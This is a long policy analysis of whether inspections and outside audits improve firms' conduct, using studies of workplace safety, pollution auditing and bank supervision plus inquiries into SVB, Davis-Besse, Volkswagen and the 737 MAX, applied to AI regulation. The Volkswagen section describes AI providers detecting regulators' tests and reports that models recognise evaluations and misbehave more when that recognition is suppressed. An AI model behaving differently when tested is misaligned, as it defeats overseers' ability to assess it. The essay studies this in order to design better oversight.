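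Government evaluators would not need that contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. But a government can put political pressure on its own staff, and it has to find people who understand the technology. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and concludes that regulators and third parties should watch developers closely while governments urgently build their own capacity.

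Expertise may not be enough if the methods are poor. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator who works on site but uses an outdated test would still miss the danger, but one who sees each new model early has more time to notice that the test is outdated.

A compulsory scheme would also raise the Fourth Amendment problem, because a government evaluator who can open any file on any day is in effect conducting a permanent inspection. Congress would probably have to require a warrant, persuade the courts that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, or make companies accept evaluators as a condition of a licence. A court might question the licence condition too if companies could not stay in business without a licence. The SAFE AI Act would be easier to defend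 in court if it specified what the evaluators could examine and for what purpose.

Voluntary schemes avoid this problem, but the company decides how much access to give. In September 2026 leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the promise may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work, but that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

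Stationing evaluators at companies is practical only where there are few companies and each could do a great deal of harm. Placing ten evaluators at each of five developers would take 50 people, while doing the same at 1,000 lenders would take 10,000, most of whom would have little to review because the models they monitor change only once a month.

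## Do inspections and outside audits change what companies do?

An inspector may find a problem at one lender without making that lender, or any other, behave better. The effect of inspections on companies' behavior is hard to measure because regulators usually visit the firms they most suspect. If inspected factories have more accidents than others, that may be because inspectors chose the more dangerous ones. The best studies therefore look at cases where the choice of which firms to inspect had little to do with their conduct, such as when firms were drawn at random or an office closed.

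### Random safety visits in California

California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (insurance payments for injuries at work).

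One worry is that inspected employers just discouraged their workers from reporting injuries. But it is easier to hide a cut finger than a lost hand, so hiding injuries would probably have raised the average cost of the remaining claims. Instead that average fell by about 19%, since 0.74 ÷ 0.91 is 0.81. (A few very expensive claims can change the total a lot, so the cost figure is probably less precise than the injury figure.)

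Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. The study is good evidence against large job losses, but with 818 workplaces it might have missed small ones. Levine also said that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a figure extrapolated from the sample. The study covers only random inspections in dangerous industries, which is its main weakness, so the 9% may not apply to offices or to inspections that follow a complaint.

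### Publicity that reaches other firms

An inspection can also affect uninspected firms that hear about it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’: Study explores impact of OSHA press releases*.

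*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the $40,000 cutoff to measure the effect of OSHA's press releases. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA's policy called for a press release only about the one fined $41,000. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces around each. Benevit's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* gives the sample as 150,000 inspections.

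After a press release, other workplaces complied much better with the safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

A regulator that publicises violations still needs inspectors. OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds a serious violation, and the releases may have frightened employers partly because an inspector might visit them next. The estimate of the releases' effect is most reliable for fines near $40,000. A press release about a $500 fine might have no effect.

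Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared how their own workers would react. Workers who read about a dangerous plant nearby may question safety at their own, demand higher pay or leave. In an article about the study, the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, although workers can publicise bad practices on social media.

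Refused loan applicants have less influence over a bank than workers have over a factory. They do not know one another, and most cannot tell whether a model made a mistake. A press release about one lender's biased model might still prompt other lenders to test theirs, especially if it described the fault in enough detail for their engineers to look for it. But it would be optimistic to expect one release to have as much effect as 210 inspections.

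### Who pays the auditor?

The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They chose about half of the plants at random, randomly assigned an auditor to each, and paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

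Under the old rules, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of a bell curve to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

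The main weakness is that the researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonuses. A government that copied only the cheapest of these might get much less improvement. The plants also had a reason to care about the reports, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off their electricity or shut them down. Honest audits would probably achieve little where the regulator has no such power or never uses it.

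### Why did twice as many inspections barely help?

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment by the same researchers with the same regulator, this time using the regulator's own inspectors. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection at a random half of 960 plants. These plants complied only slightly more often than the others.

The regulator carried out the extra visits. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking the limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, which are plants that emitted at least five times the limit.

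Before the experiment, the regulator already focused its inspections on the plants it expected to be worst. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. The experiment assigned extra inspections at random, so most went to plants that were not extreme polluters. The regulator tended to reserve its costly penalties for extreme cases. Suppose it only punishes plants that emit at least five times the limit. A manager who knows this and whose plant emits twice the limit expects no penalty, and doubling the inspections doesn't change that.

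The researchers also modeled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. In the simulations, inspections of plants chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the researchers measured the small rise in compliance directly.

The audit experiment worked better because it gave the regulator accurate readings it had lacked from plants that had looked clean in their audit reports. A very dirty plant could no longer rely on an auditor to report its pollution as just under the limit. The additional inspections mostly found modest violations that the regulator was not going to punish severely. Even when the regulator targeted its visits, it had poor information about who was polluting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

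Random inspections worked in California but barely worked in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the California study compared inspected workplaces with ones not selected for random inspection, while the Gujarat study compared plants inspected more often with plants inspected less often. The Gujarat comparison plants still got the regulator's targeted visits. Californian employers could also expect a fine for an ordinary violation, and some safety measures are cheap. A saw guard costs much less than pollution-control equipment.

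Better targeting could help in the United States too. Levine, Toffel and Johnson later studied a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA had chosen at random which eligible workplaces to inspect. Each inspection prevented about 9% of serious injuries over the next five years, and the researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the most injuries.

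This supports having an AI regulator mainly visit lenders flagged by complaints or remote tests. A few random visits would improve that targeting, because they can reveal problems at lenders the regulator had no reason to suspect.

### Bank examiners in Portugal

Bank inspections are more like AI inspections than smokestack inspections are, because the inspector mostly examines records and judgements. Central Banking's *Tough inspections help cut zombie lending, paper finds* describes how Portugal's central bank inspected the loan books of several banks in 2012 and 2013, after the country's bail-out. Many banks were still lending to "zombie" firms, which had little prospect of repaying. If a bank stopped lending, the firm would default and the bank would have to admit the loss.

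Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, found that inspected banks became 20% less likely to refinance zombie firms, many of which promptly defaulted. The inspectors had made the banks recognise the losses, so the banks no longer had a reason to keep the firms going. Their 2020 working paper put the effect at up to 9 percentage points. The two figures are compatible; for example, a drop from 45% to 36% would be both 9 percentage points and 20%.

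An earlier version of the paper reports that the banks changed their lending only in the industries that the inspectors had examined, so a bank that stopped propping up builders might have gone on propping up hotels. The study also covers only one country just after a financial crisis, when banks had unusually large losses to hide, and the regulator did not choose the banks at random.

The invented lender has a similar motive to avoid recognising a problem. It did not have to pay for more reviewers as long as nobody updated the number of wrongful refusals in its plan. An inspector who makes it record the true number removes that motive. But if the Portuguese result applies here, the lender might fix its loan-screening model and leave its recruitment software unchanged.

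### What happens when the examiners leave?

Researchers can also learn from cases where inspections stop. In 1983 the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and several nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department refused to move. Two field agents remained for almost 500 thrifts. At one thrift a week each, they would have needed nearly five years to examine them all.

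Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared thrifts that had lost their examiners with thrifts in other regions that had to follow the same rules. Those that had lost their examiners took much more risk. In 1986 the regulator sent in 250 staff from around the country, and the thrifts stopped adding to their risks, but by then it was too late to save many of them.

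In the published version of the study (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche trace the extra risk to riskier loans, faster growth and low-quality capital. They also found that the failures cost more than they would have with proper supervision, partly because the regulator was slow to close already insolvent thrifts. The written rules stayed the same throughout, but the chance that an examiner would notice a breach changed.

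Texas had an oil and property boom in the early 1980s and then a bust, so thrifts there might have gambled and failed even with a full team of examiners. The comparison with other regions and the timing of the rescue both count against this explanation, but a single episode in one part of the country can't rule it out. Deposit insurance also gave savers little reason to watch what the thrifts did with their money, so the loss of examiners may have mattered more than it would in another industry.

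Evidence from later office closures supports the same conclusion. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found that US banks lent more and took more risk after the office supervising them closed, and that more of them failed in 2008 and 2009. Nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner and had restricted large payouts to shareholders. The banks also lost advice from these supervisors that had raised their risk-adjusted returns.

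*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* compares the affected banks with similar ones in the same place at the same time, which helps separate the effect of the closures from that of local economic trouble. It attributes part of the effect to information that banks' official figures capture poorly. That is a reason to be cautious about supervising AI entirely from a distance. A regulator that receives a lender's approval rates every month might still not know that the lender has moved three of its five reviewers to debt collection. Being close to a firm isn't enough either, since examiners can see a problem and fail to make the firm fix it, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

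### Behaviour between checks

A firm that knows when someone will check can choose to behave well only at those times. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that local governments and polluters can look up in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study pollution on the other five days.

The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap appeared mainly during high-pollution periods, when cities were most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped bring about the improvement. The satellites measured haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so their readings are an imperfect measure of the air people breathed, and they cannot show which factories cut back. But a six-day cycle in air quality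 would be hard to explain if the monitors had no influence on behaviour.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) followed up this research and concluded that intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports that soot rose by about 4% when monitors that normally ran every day went offline, and by 9% on the days off at sites that ran every third day. At nearly 36% of the intermittent sites, the air was worse on average when the monitor was off. Some sites would show this pattern by chance, so the 36% figure is hard to interpret on its own.

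The same thing could easily happen at the invented lender. Suppose an auditor reviews its work on one day in six and the lender knows which day. It brings in extra loan officers for that day, and they catch 40% of the model's wrongful refusals. On the other five days a smaller team catches 25%. The auditor reports 40%, but the true average is:

(40% + 5 × 25%) ÷ 6 = 27.5%

If the model makes 600 errors a month, spread evenly over the days, 435 people remain wrongly refused, not the 360 in the audit report. The report therefore shows the lender within its limit of 400 when it is 35 over.

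The remedy takes little extra work. The auditor can choose which days to audit at random after they have passed, and work from the logs. When testing a model, the auditor can pick a random saved version instead of the one the company offers that day. Neither method works if the company can edit its logs or decide which versions to keep, so the duty to keep records matters as much as the timing of the audit.

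### Who will choose and pay AI auditors?

New AI audit duties mostly repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, in a law signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party for an annual independent audit of its compliance (DLA Piper, 2026). The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53.

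The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, contains several safeguards. The payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Its report must describe any significant departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest.

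Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the enacted law bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and requires the developer to publish a summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

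These rules would stop a developer from paying an auditor a bonus for a clean report or hiring a firm that it partly owns. They do not address the more common problem that auditors want to be rehired. Suppose an auditor makes $500,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep that client for five more years, for a total of $2.5 million. If a critical report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to switch to another firm, reporting problems honestly reduces the auditor's expected profit by $1 million.

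Fear of exposure can outweigh an auditor's incentive to write a lenient report, but only if exposure is likely enough. If a lenient report earns the auditor $1 million and has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor must expect to lose at least $20 million from discovery before honesty pays. If rechecking audits raises that chance to 20%, a loss of $5 million is enough. The Senate's text doesn't require anyone to recheck audits.

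The White House accord has fewer safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

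The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor who starts in January may have little to audit at first.

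| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat during the experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Independent technicians, for a random sample |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody has a duty to |
| White House accord | The company | The company, presumably | Not specified |

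Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude its most serious risks from the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

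Desai also describes a new scheme that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests should catch changes that a yearly audit would miss, but Zou's findings are a reason to make at least some of them unannounced.

Copying the Gujarat reforms would mean charging developers a levy and having a public body choose auditors at random and pay them from the proceeds. New York's hiring audits and the EU's platform audits could use the same method. Random selection would be fairly easy to run for thousands of employers, but harder for six AI companies. Few firms have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and some of those already work for one, so there might be only two or three to choose from.

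Rechecking a fifth of the audits would also mean rechecking about one a year. Rechecking a small part of every audit would make more sense. For example, a government laboratory could repeat ten tests that it picks after the auditor has finished. Limiting each auditor to a single three-year term and barring it from other paid work for the developer would reduce its fear of losing the client, even if the developer still paid for the audits.

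Better rules on how auditors are paid won't fix an audit that checks the wrong things. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, so an honest auditor could correctly report that a developer followed a framework whose thresholds were far too lax.

### Injuries and emissions are easier to measure

The strongest of these studies depend on outcomes that can be measured. The California study used compensation claims, technicians in Gujarat took readings in chimneys, and Zou used satellite data. If an auditor reported a false soot figure, someone else could check it by taking their own measurement.

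AI regulators rarely have as good a way to check an auditor's work. Two careful assessors may disagree about whether a loan refusal was wrong, and the largest models may not yet have caused any of the catastrophes that legislators fear. An auditor can test how often a model helps with dangerous requests, but the result depends on the test, and another auditor may reasonably choose a different one. This makes it harder to catch auditors who are too lenient and to reward auditors for accuracy as the researchers did in Gujarat.

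The effect of an AI inspection may also fade sooner than that of a machine-safety inspection. A guard fitted to a machine usually stays there, but a lender that fixes a bias in its model may unintentionally bring it back by retraining the model a month later.

The 9% fall in injuries from inspections is therefore not a good estimate of how much inspections would reduce wrongful refusals. The findings about incentives are more likely to apply to AI, because auditors want to keep their clients whatever those clients make. However, the evidence from Gujarat comes from a single regulator, which had the power to shut plants down.

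Regulators could find out more by running trials. A national supervisor with hundreds of lenders could inspect some at random, leave the others until later, and have assessors recheck loan refusals from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If the standard deviation of error rates across lenders were half the average, the regulator would need about 480 lenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction in errors. If lenders' earlier and later error rates had a correlation of 0.9, about 90 in each group would be enough. Five or six frontier developers are too few for such a trial, so the evidence on them will have to come from close study of individual cases.

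## Why have regulators with inspection powers missed serious failures?

Inspections have reduced injuries and risky lending, but some of the worst corporate failures of recent decades happened under regulators with strong inspection powers. Official inquiries into four of these failures reconstruct what the inspectors knew and why they did not stop the failure.

| Failure | What the regulator could do | Main reason it fell short |
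|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Examine the bank, lower its ratings, order changes | Slow escalation |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2002 | Station inspectors at the plant, order a shutdown | Reliance on the operator's account |
| Volkswagen, 2015 | Test cars, refuse to approve them | Tests that the cars could recognise |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Review the design, refuse to approve the aircraft | Delegation to the manufacturer |

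These cases are famous because inspection failed, so they can't show how often it succeeds. Suppose two regulators each oversee 100 firms with a dangerous fault, and one catches 96 of the faults while the other catches 60. Inquiries into the better regulator's four misses would read much like inquiries into any four of the other's. Warning signs also look clearer after a disaster. To judge whether a bank's long list of problems should have alarmed its examiners, one would need to know how many banks had equally long lists and survived.

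### Silicon Valley Bank: slow escalation

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

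On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank the day after that. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve supervised the bank together with the state. Its examiners could issue written findings for the bank to fix, lower its ratings, or begin enforcement action. They made plenty of use of the mildest tool. The Federal Reserve counted 54 findings from 2019 onwards, of which 31 were still open when the bank failed. The stronger tools came late:

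- In November 2021, examiners issued six findings on how the bank would cope if depositors withdrew their money. They considered a lower rating for governance, but decided they lacked enough support, partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.
- In May 2022, they found serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022, they finally lowered the bank's ratings and planned an informal enforcement agreement.
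- In March 2023, nearly seven months later, officials were still drafting the agreement.

One of the November 2021 findings concerned the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency. Sixteen months later, the bank had only partly fixed the problem, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says the bank responded by changing the assumptions so that the risk looked smaller.

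KPMG, SVB's outside auditor, did not raise the alarm either. It finalised its audit 14 days before the bank collapsed. According to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, KPMG did not acknowledge at least six factors it knew could threaten the bank's survival.

Sources disagree about why the examiners were so slow. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review partly blames a change in policy after 2018, when staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) rejects this and argues that supervisors were assertive but concentrated on processes instead of material risks.

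The list of open findings partly supports the testimony. Only one of the 31 findings concerned interest-rate risk, while about a dozen concerned computer systems and data security. But six concerned the risk of withdrawals, and examiners had issued all six in November 2021. The examiners had therefore identified at least one of the two problems that destroyed the bank, but they did not make the bank act.

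A newer review, which the Federal Reserve commissioned from the consultancy Starling, puts more weight on the Fed's culture. It found that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes) reports that Starling, in its second interim review, accepts that staff took substantial action but blames its failure on divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board and the regional Reserve Banks.

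Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says Starling's work also clears the 2018 law that loosened bank rules of blame. That conclusion needs caution because the first interim report mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), and the Federal Reserve released Bowman's summary without the full text. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators also questioned Starling's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening of the rules.

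The obvious reform is to decide in advance when a finding must lead to stronger action. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended clear procedures with measurable criteria for this. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures. GAO also suggested that Congress require regulators to act early on signs such as poor management or concentrated assets, because a bank's capital often falls too late to serve as a warning. Congress had not done so by February 2026.

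The Federal Reserve has also cut its supervision division by about 30% and now requires examination teams to send senior staff a monthly report of any matter where they were unsure whether to act. Such reports might have helped with SVB. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells examiners to focus on material financial risks. A finding based on a threat to a bank's soundness now requires a "significant probability of significant harm", or significant harm that has already happened. An enforcement action on similar grounds requires "abnormal" probability and harm, meaning that both must be substantially higher.

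By late 2022, SVB's bond losses and withdrawals would probably have met the test for a finding. The weaknesses in its board and risk management were among the earlier signs, but they might not have met it. The memo also tells examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless they consider the audit function ineffective. It tells them not to test whether the fix lasts.

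There is no good evidence yet that these changes make banks safer. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports higher ratings, but the Federal Reserve had changed the threshold for a well-managed bank, so the increase is weak evidence that the banks themselves improved.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the pattern at SVB. It could find that the invented lender wrongly refuses more than 400 people a month, hear the lender promise improvements, and then open another review. A better rule would give the lender a deadline to fix the problem, for example 90 days, and then require the regulator to order it to stop using the model unless a named official explained in writing why it should not. The Federal Reserve's rule against testing whether fixes last would suit AI poorly, because retraining a model can undo a fix.

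### Davis-Besse: reliance on the operator's account

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two. The programme began in the late 1970s and expanded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Residents have an office at the plant, and the operator must give them the same immediate access as its own employees. They walk through the plant, watch tests and read maintenance records, while specialists from regional offices carry out more technical inspections.

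The NRC generally rotates its resident inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to consider a similar rotation for the managers who oversee large banks, but the corporation disagreed.

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a hole in its lid about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Nobody was hurt, but only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

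The leak had left signs for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors and coated the air coolers, which workers had to clean repeatedly. A plant report from April 2000 included a photograph of rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. The resident inspectors had access to that report, but the NRC did not follow it up.

The NRC had another chance in 2001, after other plants found cracked nozzles. It asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown the following spring, and assured the NRC that its earlier inspections had been adequate. FirstEnergy did not say that boric acid deposits had hidden part of the lid.

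Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

GAO found in 2004 that the NRC asked FirstEnergy fewer questions because it regarded the company as a good performer. Access was not the main problem. Nobody could safely examine the lid while the reactor was running, but inspectors could have looked at it during the 2000 shutdown or insisted on seeing the video from the company's own inspection.

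In 2003 the NRC ordered operators to examine the bare metal of reactor lids and test the nozzles at set intervals. The requirement seems to work. In 2010, an examination at Davis-Besse found flaws in about a third of the nozzles on its replacement lid, before the steel had suffered any comparable damage. This is good evidence that a compulsory test can catch a known fault, but much weaker evidence that resident inspectors have become better at noticing unfamiliar ones. The inspection programme may also change, since a presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens.

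Evaluators stationed in AI companies could make the same mistake by relying on the company's summaries of its safety tests, from which they would learn little. Each month, they should choose a few tests, examine the raw results and rerun the tests. They also need a way to pass on odd observations, because a specialist elsewhere may see the significance of a strange pattern in a log when the person who finds it does not.

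### Volkswagen: tests that the cars could recognise

US and European regulators used to test car emissions mainly in laboratories, where a car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to exploit this. In the American cars, the software detected tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

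The EPA could test any model and refuse to approve it for sale. But repeating the standard test would only have produced more passes.

Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, brought the cheating to light. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. In 2013 the researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the California regulator's laboratory.

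Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Regulators needed the power to withhold approval as well as the power to test, because the company did not confess until it stood to lose sales, even though road tests had revealed the discrepancy.

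European authorities had even less excuse for missing the illegal software. A European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that the European Commission's own scientists had measured high emissions on the road years earlier. National authorities still did not look for the software.

In response to the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict. The EU began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars without warning their drivers, have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under the new rules. The basic legal limit had not changed, so the road tests probably explain much of the drop, although the scandal also put pressure on carmakers.

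An AI provider could cheat as Volkswagen did, by detecting a regulator's questions and sending them to a better-behaved model. The EU's power to stop a provider from logging official tests makes this harder. But a model may recognise a test without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 notes that it has become more common for models to recognise tests. In some experiments, models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

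A failed test still reveals a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence. The regulator could make a test of the lender's model harder to recognise by mixing altered copies of real applications into the normal flow over several weeks. A thousand invented applications arriving in one afternoon, in pairs identical except for the name, would be about as easy to recognise as a test of a car on rollers.

### Boeing 737 MAX: delegation to the manufacturer

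The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role. It still paid their salaries, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee.

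The 737 MAX had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. It was first designed for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the largest single movement from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

The FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's unit, and important FAA staff did not know how much more powerful MCAS had become. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training, who had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

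Delegation explains the first crash better than the second. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. As at SVB, officials knew about a serious danger but responded too mildly.

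A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including significant changes to systems such as MCAS. It gives the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors.

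Evidence on the wider reform is mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers, but also found that the FAA had failed to make sure Boeing corrected repeated problems. This was a manufacturing fault, so it doesn't directly test the new design rules, but it suggests that changing who signs the paperwork had not fixed the FAA's supervision. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft.

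Under the EU Act, most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance before launch, with no outside check. Regulators could hardly avoid delegating this work for thousands of systems, but they can choose which checks to keep. The MCAS case suggests that they should look again whenever a system gains more power to act. If the invented lender tells its regulator that the model only advises loan officers, and later lets it refuse everyone below a certain score automatically, the original assessment no longer describes the system, even if only one line of code changes. The lender should have to report that change before making it, and the regulator's own staff should review it.

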